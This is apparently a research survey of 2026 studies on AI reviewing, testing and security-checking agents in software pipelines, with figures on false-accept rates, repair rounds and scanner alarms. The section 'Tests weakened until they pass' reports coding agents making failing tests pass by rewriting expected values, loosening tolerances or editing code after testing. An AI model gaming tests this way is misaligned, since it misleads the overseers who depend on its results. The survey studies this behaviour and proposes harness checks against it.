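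Reviewing agents catch somewhat more faults at higher effort settings. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, raising the setting from low to high reduced the false accept rate from 67 to 45 percent for Opus 5.5, from 65 to 49 percent for Sonnet 5.5, and from 78 to 51 percent for Haiku 5.5, though the drop for Sonnet could be chance. An Opus review cost about 9 cents on average. A Haiku review at high effort cost about 8 percent as much as an Opus review at medium effort, but the experiment was too small to show which was more accurate. At these prices, the money spent on reviews matters less than the faults reviewers miss and the sound work they send back.

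### Models reviewing their own work

Cuadron and Gupta also provide direct evidence on whether a model is a poor judge of its own code. The three OpenAI models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own faulty changes, compared with 37 to 52 percent of other models' faulty changes. Opus 5.5 accepted 91 percent of its own and 75 percent of the others'. For four of the ten models, the difference was within 5 percentage points and could be due to chance.

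The OpenAI models also rejected fewer of their own correct changes, 14 to 34 percent compared with 45 to 61 percent of other models'. Both differences are about 30 points, so these models seem to accept more of whatever they wrote, right or wrong, without being much worse at telling the two apart. A firm that replaced self-review with one of these models reviewing another model's code would catch more faults but also reject much more correct work. This may help explain why TeamBench's mixed teams showed no clear gain from a Verifier made by another provider.

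### Reviewers with tools

How much a reviewer gains from being able to run code depends on what it runs. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers wrote and ran tests in nearly every review, but even the best reviewer's tests failed the faulty change and passed its correct counterpart in only 13 percent of pairs. A reviewer that misreads the request will probably write tests based on the same misreading.

In a side experiment, Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 programs with permission to run Python. It caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 18.2 percent of the correct ones. It used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it rewrote the program and ran only its own version. Those runs could show that the rewrite worked, but not that the submitted program was wrong.

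Reviewing agents judge patches much better when they have reliable test results. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six models judge patches written by GPT-5.4. Most of the six were older or smaller than GPT-5.4. When they saw the results of the benchmark's official tests, five of the six caught more faults and rejected fewer good patches, and two judged all 122 patches correctly. Guo and colleagues present this as an upper limit, because the same tests decided which patches counted as correct, so the reviewers nearly had the answer already.

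A firm doesn't have official tests for new work, so Guo and colleagues also tried generated tests and kept only those that failed on the code before the patch. Using these tests and an automatic search for errors the patch introduced, the reviewer caught 76 percent of faulty patches but rejected 66 percent of good ones. Most of the false rejections were in cases the automatic checks could not settle.

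Reading a patch is often not enough to find its bugs. One change to Django was supposed to make a yes-or-no filter refuse any other value, so the writer added a check that the value was True or False. The code looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the filter still accepted 1. A reviewer who knows this rule may see the problem at once, but a test that tries the number 1 finds it even if nobody knows the rule.

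### What a rejection leads to

A rejection is useful only if somebody repairs the change, so a firm should also measure what the writer does next. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the agent's own earlier code. On average, agents finished 51 percent of the sequences with all the hidden tests passing. The figure rose to 59 percent when agents were told after each failed request that verification had failed and were allowed one repair. Part of the benefit comes from later requests, which failed about twice as often when built on faulty code as when built on sound code. With repairs, however, the share of sequences in which a passing test later broke also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model.

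That message came from hidden tests and was always right. A real reviewer also rejects some sound work, which Cuadron and Gupta imitated by rejecting correct changes at random. In about 98 percent of cases, the work still passed after the needless repair. False rejections therefore seem to waste time more than they damage code, at least with the two OpenAI models in this test. Rejecting one sound change in ten lowered the share of completed sequences by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them canceled most of the gain.

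A detailed rejection helps more if it contains something the writing agent doesn't know. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, the outside checker's findings raised the repair rate for rule violations from 26 to 69 percent for Haiku 4.5, from 46 to 90 percent for Sonnet 5.5 and from 45 to 93 percent for Fable 5.1. Nearly all of the gain came from rules that were not visible in the code. When the rule was visible, the agents working alone repaired 14 or 15 of 15 cases, and Haiku repaired only 11 with the findings.

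Checking more often does not replace better information. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), an agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5 percent of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks by itself. Having a verifier check candidate actions at every step raised this to 76.2 percent, a gain of three or four tasks, at 2.16 times the cost. Giving the agent the verifier as a tool lowered the rate to 70.2 percent and still cost 1.40 times as much as running the agent alone.

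### Approval before each trial

If trying a change is quick and informative, an approval step before the trial can slow learning. *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect with agents that program a two-armed robot. A researcher agent set the goals, and an engineer agent wrote programs and tried them on the robot. For part of the project, a reviewer read every program before it ran and could reject it but not edit it.

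The median time from the result of one trial to the start of the next was 16.9 minutes with the reviewer and 3.4 minutes without. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, six rounds of submission, rejection and revision took a median of 8.5 minutes each. During 45 hours with the reviewer, the robot never verifiably placed a disk on a peg. In the next phase, without the reviewer, it verifiably placed one 2.8 hours after it first tried to grasp a disk.

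The last comparison exaggerates the harm, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the phase without the reviewer came second and could build on what the agents had learned in the first. The waiting times are better evidence, but they also come from different phases, and only 9 of the 49 intervals were without review. None of these figures includes what the reviewer may have prevented, such as a collision that damaged the robot. When software can run safely in a test environment, the reviewer has less to prevent, and it usually makes sense to run the tests first and give the reviewer the results.

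### Replacing a separate judge with self-evaluation

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MASTA*, ran the opposite experiment by removing a separate judge from a working team. The team translates written descriptions of security protocols into formal models for Tamarin, a program that proves or disproves security properties. Two agents write the models. A third, the Arbiter, reads Tamarin's verdict after each step, decides which agent acts next and sends problems back to the agent responsible, but writes nothing itself.

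In a test on five protocols, Xiao and colleagues removed the Arbiter and had each writing agent judge and revise its own output instead. Three of the five quality scores fell to zero, including the share of planted security flaws that the models exposed, which had been 100 percent with the Arbiter.

The Arbiter also schedules the work, so removing it took away both functions, and the fall from 100 percent to zero doesn't show that self-evaluation is worthless. OpenCode, a general coding agent that ran on the same model and evaluated its own work after every stage, exposed 87 percent of the planted flaws across the full set of ten protocols, while the team with the Arbiter exposed all of them. This suggests that the loss of scheduling accounts for much of the collapse. The benefit of a separate judge is probably closer to that 13-point gap than to the full collapse, although OpenCode differs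 from the team in other ways.

Over all 149 modeling tasks, the team with the Arbiter took longer than OpenCode (52.3 hours against 39.6) but used only about a quarter as many tokens (111 million against 425 million), so separation did not clearly take more resources in this comparison.

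## Measuring what a testing agent adds

A tester runs a change and reports the input it tried, the result it expected and the result it got. The writer can reproduce this evidence, but can only agree or disagree with the judgment a reviewer forms by reading the change.

Running code exposes faults that reading it tends to miss. *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (2026) describes agents that assessed and revised their projects without compiling them. The agents could fill in missing requirements but could not systematically find missing imports or functions that two files defined differently, both of which a compiler reports automatically.

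A tester also fits separation of duties more easily than a reviewer that rewrites, because it doesn't need to change the product. *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) describes a testing agent that reproduces failures and reruns earlier tests but does not modify the application. In the study, 20 of 30 people preferred the application built with AppLooper, and three preferred the one from a simpler process that already had an independent evaluator. But AppLooper added simulated users and a simulated owner as well as the tester, so the result doesn't show what the tester contributed.

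### The write, test and repair loop

Suppose again that a checkout page should refuse negative quantities. The tester writes a test that orders −1 shirts and expects an error. The harness runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little harm. If the page accepts the order, the writer receives the failing test's output, edits the code and resubmits it. The harness then reruns every test, in case the edit broke something else. The loop ends when all the tests pass or the agents reach a limit on rounds.

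Tests can be written before or after the code, by the agent that writes the code or by another agent. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), one main agent writes the code only after the tests exist. It then works through a list of features, running the tests and fixing failures for each. AgentCoder, a system covered in the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), generates its tests independently of the code and stops its loop after at most five rounds.

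Tests written after the code often inherit its faults. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou and Tambon, 2026) found that tests generated after faulty code had a fault detection rate of 14 percent, significantly lower than that of tests generated independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), when models saw faulty code, 3.84 percent of the tests they wrote confirmed the fault, 2.98 percent exposed it, and the rest did neither.

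A separate testing agent loses some of its independence if it reads the code first. A coding agent that writes its own tests before the code avoids copying from the code, but it can still misread the request in the same way when writing both. The safest arrangement is for a different agent to write the tests from the request alone.

Generated tests can also be wrong. In *REAgent* (2026), which generates tests from reported issues, the average share of correct test scripts ranged from 23 to 46 percent and rose with more iterations. When a model was asked for tests without further guidance, the share was 13 percent. REAgent's tests still helped agents solve more issues, but a failing test doesn't prove that the code is wrong.

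### Removing the tester

Three research groups each built a pipeline with a testing agent, then measured its results without that agent. *AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) had agents fix reported issues in Python projects. *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write Java programs from detailed descriptions of how people would use a tourism system. *CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents build whole Python libraries from a written specification.

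| | AgentForge | TraceDev | CodeTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Tasks in the ablation | 100 issues | 58 use cases | 24 libraries, five runs each |
| Measure | Issues solved | Tests passed | Tests passed |
| With the tester | 42% | 47.2% | 55.0% |
| Without it | 28% | 13.9% | 47.8% |
| Limit on repair rounds | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Tokens per task, whole team | 18,700 | 47,234 | About 533,000 |
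| Time per task, whole team | Not reported | 535 seconds | 30 node-hours |

None of the three gives token or time figures for the pipeline without its tester, so how much of either the tester adds is unknown. CodeTeam's resource figures come from a larger set of 104 tasks and a slightly different set-up.

AgentForge's ablation removed one role at a time. The full team solved 42 of 100 issues. It solved 38 without its Critic, which gives a final verdict, 31 without its Debugger, 28 without its Tester and 19 without its Planner. The 14-issue drop without the Tester is unlikely to be chance unless more than about 40 of the 100 issues had different outcomes in the two runs. The four-issue drop without the Critic could easily be chance. Without the Debugger, the team could still run tests but had no agent to act on failures, and it solved 11 fewer issues. Most of the Tester's value therefore seems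 to depend on the repairs that follow.

A single call to GPT-4o solved 14 percent of issues. The full team used about 2.8 times as many tokens and solved 40 percent of the full set of 300 issues. At the token prices that Kumar and colleagues state, an attempt cost about $0.085 for the team and $0.031 for the single call. (They print higher totals, $0.1445 and $0.054, which don't match those prices.) Each solved issue therefore cost about $0.21 with the team and $0.22 with the single call.

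The drop in TraceDev is much larger, at 33 points, yet the programs were almost as long without the Tester (409 lines against 416). The Tester also compiles the code, and a Java program that doesn't compile fails every test. Much of the drop may therefore come from simple errors that any agent with a compiler could have fixed. One such error can fail all the tests for a use case, so the 962 tests in the evaluation provide less evidence than 962 independent tests would.

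CodeTeam gives the most careful estimate. Its quality-assurance (QA) agent writes temporary tests from the specification and sends failures back for repair. Switching this agent off lowered the score by 7.2 points (95 percent interval, 4.3 to 10.1). It was the only one of the eight changes Wang and colleagues tried on these tasks whose effect was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

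CodeTeam's QA agent was less useful for deciding what to release. In 520 runs, it accepted 282 libraries and rejected 238. The accepted libraries passed 55.2 percent of the official tests on average, compared with 40.0 percent for the rejected ones. No library passed every official test, so all 282 acceptances were wrong by that strict standard.

### Execution or a second party

These ablations show that a pipeline with testing and repair beats the same pipeline without them. They don't show that a second agent has to do the testing, because removing the tester often removes the only step that runs the code. The total gain has two parts:

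total gain = (writer that runs its own tests − writer that cannot run code) + (team with a tester − writer that runs its own tests).

The first bracket is the value of execution, and the second is the value of a separate party. The ablations lack the control needed to measure these values, which is a single agent with the same tools and budget as the team, graded by the same hidden tests.

AgentForge has something close to this control. A single GPT-4o agent that could read files, write code and run tests solved 12 percent of the 300 issues, compared with 40 percent for the team. But the control was probably too constrained to show what one agent can do. It could take only ten steps, while single agents in a study of similar issues, discussed below, averaged 20 to 47 calls. It also did slightly worse than the single call with no tools.

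CodeTeam has a better-matched control, a single agent given almost the same computing time as the team. The single agent passed 45.8 percent of the tests, compared with 48.3 percent for the team. Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for this 2.5-point gap, but their comparison of CodeTeam with another team on the same tasks had a margin of about 2.7 points either way, so the gap could be due to chance. They describe the single agent's computing time but not its tools, so it is unclear how much testing the agent did.

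*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested a more independent arrangement on 17 engineering software tasks in finite element analysis, which predicts how an object bends or stretches by dividing it into small pieces. The tester wrote its tests from the specification and could run the compiled program but not read its source. It sent the writer comments and the names of failing tests, and only the tester could approve the final version. Each arrangement attempted every task five times.

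| Writer | Tester | Correct programs, of 85 | Chance that three attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, unable to run code | None | 70 | 68.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, unable to run code | None | 74 | 79.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 84.7% |

The team with Astra as writer had the best results in the study, at $65.72 for its 85 runs. Fable gained much less from a tester, producing only one more correct program. Neither model worked alone with the ability to run code, so the table can't separate the effect of running code from the effect of adding a second agent. Claude Opus 5, another model in the study, did work alone with that ability, and running and revising its own code raised its chance of three successes from 65.9 to 77.1 percent, at $38.54 for 85 runs. If Astra had gained as much that way, execution would explain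 more than half of its improvement. Hamdi and colleagues recommend testing this with a single agent on the same computing budget.

In one of their cases, Fable's first program for a stretching material matched a known solution almost exactly. Astra, the separate tester, then tried other loads and shapes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable's first correction left four failures. Astra then moved the object's whole edge sideways by a fixed distance, which should move the interior by the same distance, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and its third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the hidden tests. A single agent could have run the same tests, but Fable had not found these errors before submitting its first version.

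Strong models may gain little from writing more tests of their own. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied single agents on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created test files for only 2.4 percent of the issues and solved 71.8 percent, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. Those figures compare different models, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four models:

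| Model | New instruction | Change in issues solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 0 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | −5 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | −13 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | −9 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in issues solved is statistically significant, but banning new tests might still do harm. For Kimi, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run the project's existing tests and try out code without saving a test file, so the experiment measured the value of extra test files, not the value of running code. Testers may have added so much in TraceDev and CodeTeam partly because the agents there started without an existing program or its tests.

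Execution isn't always necessary either. *Code as Agent Harness* cites a system in which a model that only simulated running the code did almost as well as a version with a real compiler. Another system predicted test results with at least 98 percent precision and recall on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. A model can trace a few lines of code more easily than a large project with many dependencies.

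An ablation can also change how often a team gets feedback. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied this on mathematics problems, using teams in which a reviewer decided when to submit an answer to an evaluator that knew the solution. With one model, the team corrected 19.8 percent of its wrong first answers. With the same roles but a forced submission in every round, it corrected 61.3 percent, because the reviewer had been withholding answers that the evaluator could have helped fix. A software experiment should therefore record how many test results each arrangement receives, since a tester that seems unhelpful may only be running too late.

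### Checking the tests with planted faults

Agents that run their own tests can still submit faulty programs. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 such submissions from single agents and used other models to classify what had gone wrong. In 73 percent, the tests left out relevant cases, and in 70 percent, the agent relied on checks too general to show that the numbers were right. In 28.5 percent, the tests and the program contained the same error. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results. The program passed Kimi K3's own tests but failed four of five official checks.

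A firm can measure how well its tests find faults by planting some. It starts with a program that it trusts, makes copies with one known fault each, and runs the tester's tests on all of them. The result is

catch rate = faulty copies that fail at least one test ÷ faulty copies.

Copies whose behavior hasn't changed don't count. The tests must also pass on the original, or a tester could score 100 percent by rejecting everything. If the tests catch 45 of 50 faults, the rate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 78 to 97.

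Hamdi and colleagues used a stricter score, in which each test had to accept a correct program and reject every faulty one assigned to it. Astra's tests succeeded 82.6 percent of the time and Fable's 49.9 percent, although Fable was the better writer when neither could run code, so a firm's best writer may not be its best tester.

Some planted faults should be plausible misreadings of the request, because ordinary ones, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, won't reveal whether the tester shares the writer's misunderstanding. For example, the checkout page might refuse zero as well as negative quantities, or show an error but still record the order. The tester should write tests twice, once from the request alone and once with the faulty program in view. If the catch rate is much lower with the program in view, the program is misleading the tester, and the firm should have the tester write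 tests before seeing any code.

Code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run, is no substitute for checking whether the tests catch faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage measured on faulty code is a poor predictor of whether the tests will catch the fault. A test can run the faulty line and record its wrong answer as the expected one.

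### Tests weakened until they pass

An agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test, which happened in 12 percent of the 249 faulty submissions. In one, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong answer. Another 4 percent had checks that were too loose from the start. GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so a program that always answered zero would have passed.

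Barring the writer from editing tests prevents the most direct abuse, but the tester may still weaken them. Sometimes it also has good reason to remove a test that is wrong. The harness should therefore save every version of every test. Before release, it should run the original tests on the final program and send any new failures to someone other than the writer, along with the reason for each change. Running the current tests on the planted faults again also helps, because a lower catch rate means the tests have become weaker. The harness should also confirm that the released program is the one it tested. In 6 percent of the faulty submissions, the agent had edited the program after its last test.

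### Repair rounds that stop paying

Repair tends to help less with each round. AgentForge's results improved little after two retries, and six of the 30 failures Kumar and colleagues examined involved repeated unsuccessful repairs. In such cases, the Debugger often received almost the same error message after each attempt.

To choose a limit, a firm can run hidden tests after each round and count the programs fixed, minus any broken. Take the invented pipeline from earlier, in which each round costs $1.90 per change. Suppose 30 changes need a second round, which fixes 18 of them. A third round fixes four of the remaining 12, and a fourth fixes one of the remaining eight. The cost per fix is

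second round: 30 × $1.90 ÷ 18 = $3.17

third round: 12 × $1.90 ÷ 4 = $5.70

fourth round: 8 × $1.90 ÷ 1 = $15.20.

If a person could repair each change for $10, the firm should stop after the third round. It can stop sooner on changes that still produce the same error message, and give them to a person or to an agent with a fresh context. The count has to come from hidden tests, because the tester's own results would also improve if an agent weakened the tests.

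## Measuring what security checks add, and how many firms run them

A program can pass every test in the repair loop and still be easy to attack, because testers mostly check what the request asks for, while attackers look for anything else the program does. For example, a tester might confirm that customers can see their own addresses on the checkout page, but is less likely to check whether changing a number in the link opens another customer's address.

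*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt the part of a Java application that imports archives. Kimi compiled its code and wrote 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because Kimi had used a file-reading library in its default mode, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe mode and passed both sets of tests.

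### Forms of the security role

A static scanner, such as Semgrep, Bandit or CodeQL, examines code without running it and flags lines that match known dangerous patterns. A dependency scanner checks a program's outside packages against public lists of known flaws, so it can't find a new flaw in the firm's own code. A security-reviewing agent reads a change and explains how someone could attack it, and some also write and run the attacks. A human specialist can do the same work, usually more slowly, and can also settle questions of policy, such as which employees may see a customer's address.

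A scanner separates duties only if the writing agent can't switch it off or dismiss its findings. An agent that is allowed to label a finding a false alarm is in effect approving its own work.

### Scoring working code and secure code

A program that does nothing passes every security test, so a secure rate means little by itself. The share of programs that both work and are secure is more useful. Benchmarks measure it by running functional and security tests on the same program. *MACGen* (2026) describes two such benchmarks. CWEval has ordinary test cases and others that try to trigger a particular weakness, and BaxBench runs expert-written attacks against a working web application.

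Wu and colleagues built the broadest recent benchmark, LSCBench, from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. For each one, they removed the flawed function, the whole file or a larger part of the project, which gave 450 tasks. They then asked an agent to write the missing code from a specification that doesn't mention security. The six models they tested wrote working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of tasks, but only 16.4 to 25.1 percent of the results were also secure.

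These benchmarks are better for comparing two pipelines on the same tasks than for predicting how often a firm's ordinary agent-written changes are insecure. Every task centers on a place where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and Wu and colleagues favored the harder cases. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports a much higher figure from the security company Veracode, which followed more than 100 models for a year on its own tests and found that the security pass rate stayed at 56 percent.

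LSCBench also shows that a firm should worry most about code that reveals information to the wrong person. Across the six models, 0.7 percent of attempts were working and secure when that was the danger, compared with 34 percent when the danger was a memory error, which a programmer can prevent with a check beside the risky line. The code doesn't specify who may see what, so the agent has to know the firm's policy or think to ask.

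### Adding a reminder, a scanner or an attacker

The security check that takes the least work is a sentence in the prompt. Wu and colleagues reran four models with an added sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Steering, which runs Semgrep after each line the model writes. If Semgrep raises an alarm, their software deletes the flagged code, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue.

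In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested FALCON, a system in which an attacker agent writes scripts that attack the new code. FALCON runs the scripts in a sandbox, a checker judges from the record whether an attack succeeded, and the writer gets up to five rounds to fix the code. Some scripts give a false success, for example by performing the forbidden operation themselves, so FALCON discards any script whose result didn't come from the code under attack. It discarded 11 percent of the scripts in tests on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python tasks in real projects.

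| Check added | Benchmark (tasks) and writer | Working code | Working and secure code | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | LSCBench (450), GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | Not reported |
| Reminder | LSCBench (450), GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | Not reported |
| Reminder | LSCBench (450), DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | Not reported |
| Steering | RiskyPy (73), DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 96.3% → 82.2% | 52.5% → 64.4% | 1.7 times |
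| Self-criticism, no scanner | RiskyPy (73), DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 96.3% → 89.5% | 52.5% → 63.5% | 18.3 times |
| Steering | BaxBench (84), DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 65.9% → 48.0% | 38.9% → 28.6% | 0.9 to 1.9 times |
| FALCON | SusVibes (186), GPT-5.4 | 68.8% → 71.0% | 20.3% → 25.3% | Not reported |

The SusVibes figures are averages over three coding agents. The "working and secure" column gives the share that met that benchmark's own security criterion.

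The one-sentence reminder raised the share of code that was both working and secure by 15 to 22 points for three of the four models, including Qwen3.8-Max, and barely changed the share that worked. It did almost nothing for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and even the best model still failed more than half the tasks. Results stayed among the lowest for flaws that depend on an unstated policy. A firm should therefore add the reminder before it measures any other security check, or it may attribute gains to a new agent that the reminder alone would have brought. None of these three experiments compares a separate security agent with a writer given the reminder on the same budget, so they don't show how much the second agent itself contributes.

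Prompting had worse results in an earlier experiment. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), which introduced SusVibes, either asked agents to name the likely security risk before writing code or told them what it was. Both methods produced slightly more secure solutions but consistently less working code. The agents in LSCBench are newer, and a general reminder may distract them less than a specific risk does, but nobody seems to have tested which explains the difference.

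Using scanners led to more broken programs. On RiskyPy, Steering raised their share from 4 to 18 percent. This could still be worthwhile, because ordinary tests catch broken programs far more readily than insecure ones. The share of programs that worked but were insecure, which those tests would miss, fell from 44 to 18 percent. However, RiskyPy suits scanners unusually well, because its creators kept only tasks on which a scanner had flagged a model's solution. A model also judged which programs were secure, and when two human experts labeled a sample of 50, they agreed on only 33.

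Steering made results worse overall on BaxBench. The task required the application to accept connections from any network address, a setting that Semgrep flags as dangerous. The three models in the study removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. Neither of the two older Qwen models improved significantly with any method on any benchmark. Lunghi and colleagues found that scanner warnings help most when a capable model can fix the problem in one place, such as by swapping one file-reading library for a safer one.

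Steering used few extra tokens but added a lot of time relative to the writing time. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, writing a program with steering took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as writing it without steering. The model needed only one to three seconds per program without steering, so even the longest delay was under half a minute.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a pipeline that scans code and has a model fix the findings. The fixes introduced new vulnerabilities in 15 to 22 percent of cases, so the harness should repeat the security checks after every fix, just as it reruns the tests.

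### When the check grades itself

A firm can't measure a scanner's usefulness by its alarms alone. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6 percent of the working but insecure programs, so a firm that counted alarms would have missed nearly all of those programs. On RiskyPy, all 12 of Lunghi and colleagues' comparisons showed a significant rise in working programs with no alarms, but only two showed a significant rise in working programs that the independent judge rated secure.

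Le and colleagues found the same problem when models act as checkers. They had GPT-5.4 mini repair its answers to CWEval's tasks over five rounds, using feedback from four checks. They compared the number of programs each check counted as secure with the number that passed the hidden tests.

| Source of feedback | Gain by the check's own count (points) | Gain in working and secure code (points) |
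|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| A model reading the code | 16.0 | 0 |
| An attacker writing tests with expected results | 11.8 | −1.7 |

The writer had the same number of rounds in each case, so extra rounds alone don't explain FALCON's gain. GPT-5.4 mini was also the attacker and the final judge, which suggests that a copy of the writer can be a useful security checker if it has to produce a working attack. Part of the advantage may be specific to CWEval's short tasks, since FALCON gained only 3 to 5 points on SusVibes.

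In a separate test of accuracy, CodeQL caught 34 percent of insecure programs and wrongly flagged 18 percent of secure ones. GPT-5.2, reading the code, caught 72 percent and wrongly flagged half of the secure ones. FALCON's checker caught over 99 percent and wrongly flagged under 3 percent, but it was judging attacks taken from the benchmark, which the attacker in a firm would have to devise.

### Agents that review for security

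In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents' security reviews of 265 code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a real vulnerability into a large project such as Firefox or OpenSSL. The agents received each change and the surrounding code, but no hint about the flaw. They got credit only if Claude Opus 5.5 judged that they had explained the flaw's cause.

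| Reviewing agent | Flaws found | Cost per change | Minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 sol with Codex Security | 47.5% | $3.74 | 7.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The top three don't differ significantly in flaws found, so on these figures Opus is the best value. Software built for security review didn't reliably improve results. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 sol found and made the review five times as expensive. A security harness from Anthropic raised Opus's share by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the usual cost.

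These results aren't directly comparable with those of ordinary reviewers, such as the Opus 5.5 reviewer that accepted 77 percent of faulty changes in Cuadron and Gupta's test, though they look much better. Those reviewers had to decide whether to accept each change, while Yang and colleagues' agents only had to list problems. Every change had a flaw, and agents weren't penalized for reporting other problems as well. When agents scanned repaired versions, they still reported something in a file that had held the flaw about three-quarters of the time. Some of those reports may describe other real faults, so the experiment can't give a false-alarm rate.

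The misses also create work. In 68 percent of them, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause. A programmer who follows such a report could spend an hour on harmless code and leave the real flaw in place, although a careful one might find it.

### The cost of false alarms

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) gives unusually concrete figures from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, where a scanner checks every commit (a saved change) before it can go in. Researchers examined a set of alarms and found 105 real bugs and 328 false alarms. Each alarm takes 10 to 20 minutes of a person's time, because up to two people inspect it. The number of alarms handled per real bug is

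(328 + 105) ÷ 105 = 4.1,

so finding one real bug takes 41 to 82 minutes of inspection. The researchers had left some cases out of this set, and counting them puts the false share above 90 percent. That means at least 10 alarms, or 100 to 200 minutes, per real bug. The alarms cover bugs in general, and a scanner limited to security may do better or worse.

Vendors and researchers often quote a different number, the share of sound code that a scanner flags. *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025) cites figures from about 1 percent, which Veracode claims for its own product, to 36 percent for a Checkmarx scanner on a public benchmark. As with reviewing agents, most alarms can be false even when this share is low, if real flaws are rare. If 1 change in 100 has a security flaw, a scanner that catches every flaw but flags 5 percent of sound changes raises about five false alarms for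 each real one.

False alarms can cost more than the check itself. At $0.44 a change, having Opus review 100 changes costs $44. If one of the 100 has a flaw and the agent finds 74 percent of such flaws, that is about $59 per flaw found. If the agent also raises 10 false alarms, each taking 15 minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour, they add $150 and raise the cost per flaw found to about $262.

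Alarms also affect throughput. The hypothetical pipeline described earlier finishes 4.2 changes an hour. With one alarm for every ten changes, a person would spend about six minutes an hour on alarms. With one alarm per change, the alarms would take more than the whole hour, and that person would become the bottleneck if alarms hold up releases.

A model can sort the alarms first. In *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025), this cut Semgrep's false alarms from 225 to 20 and the average sorting time by 91 percent. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) warns that an agent filtering alarms may also discard real vulnerabilities. A firm can measure how often this happens by planting known flaws, as with tests, and having a person inspect a sample of the alarms the agent dismissed.

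### What telemetry shows about firms

Data that software collects automatically is better evidence of what firms do than their survey answers. The monitoring company Datadog based its *State of DevSecOps* (2026) on tens of thousands of applications it observes for customers. (DevSecOps is the practice of running security checks throughout development and release instead of once at the end.) Datadog found that 87 percent of organizations were running at least one service with a known exploitable vulnerability, and that 40 percent of all services had one.

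For that finding, Datadog looked only at applications that already use its dependency scanner, so their owners were running vulnerable software despite having a tool that could report the flaws. This shows that firms with a scanner don't always act on what it finds. The owners didn't necessarily choose to release flawed code, because many vulnerabilities become public only after a release, and a team may not have read the alert. Many flaws were also less urgent than first rated. Only 18 percent of the "critical" vulnerabilities in outside packages stayed critical after Datadog took into account whether each service was in live use and how likely an attack was.

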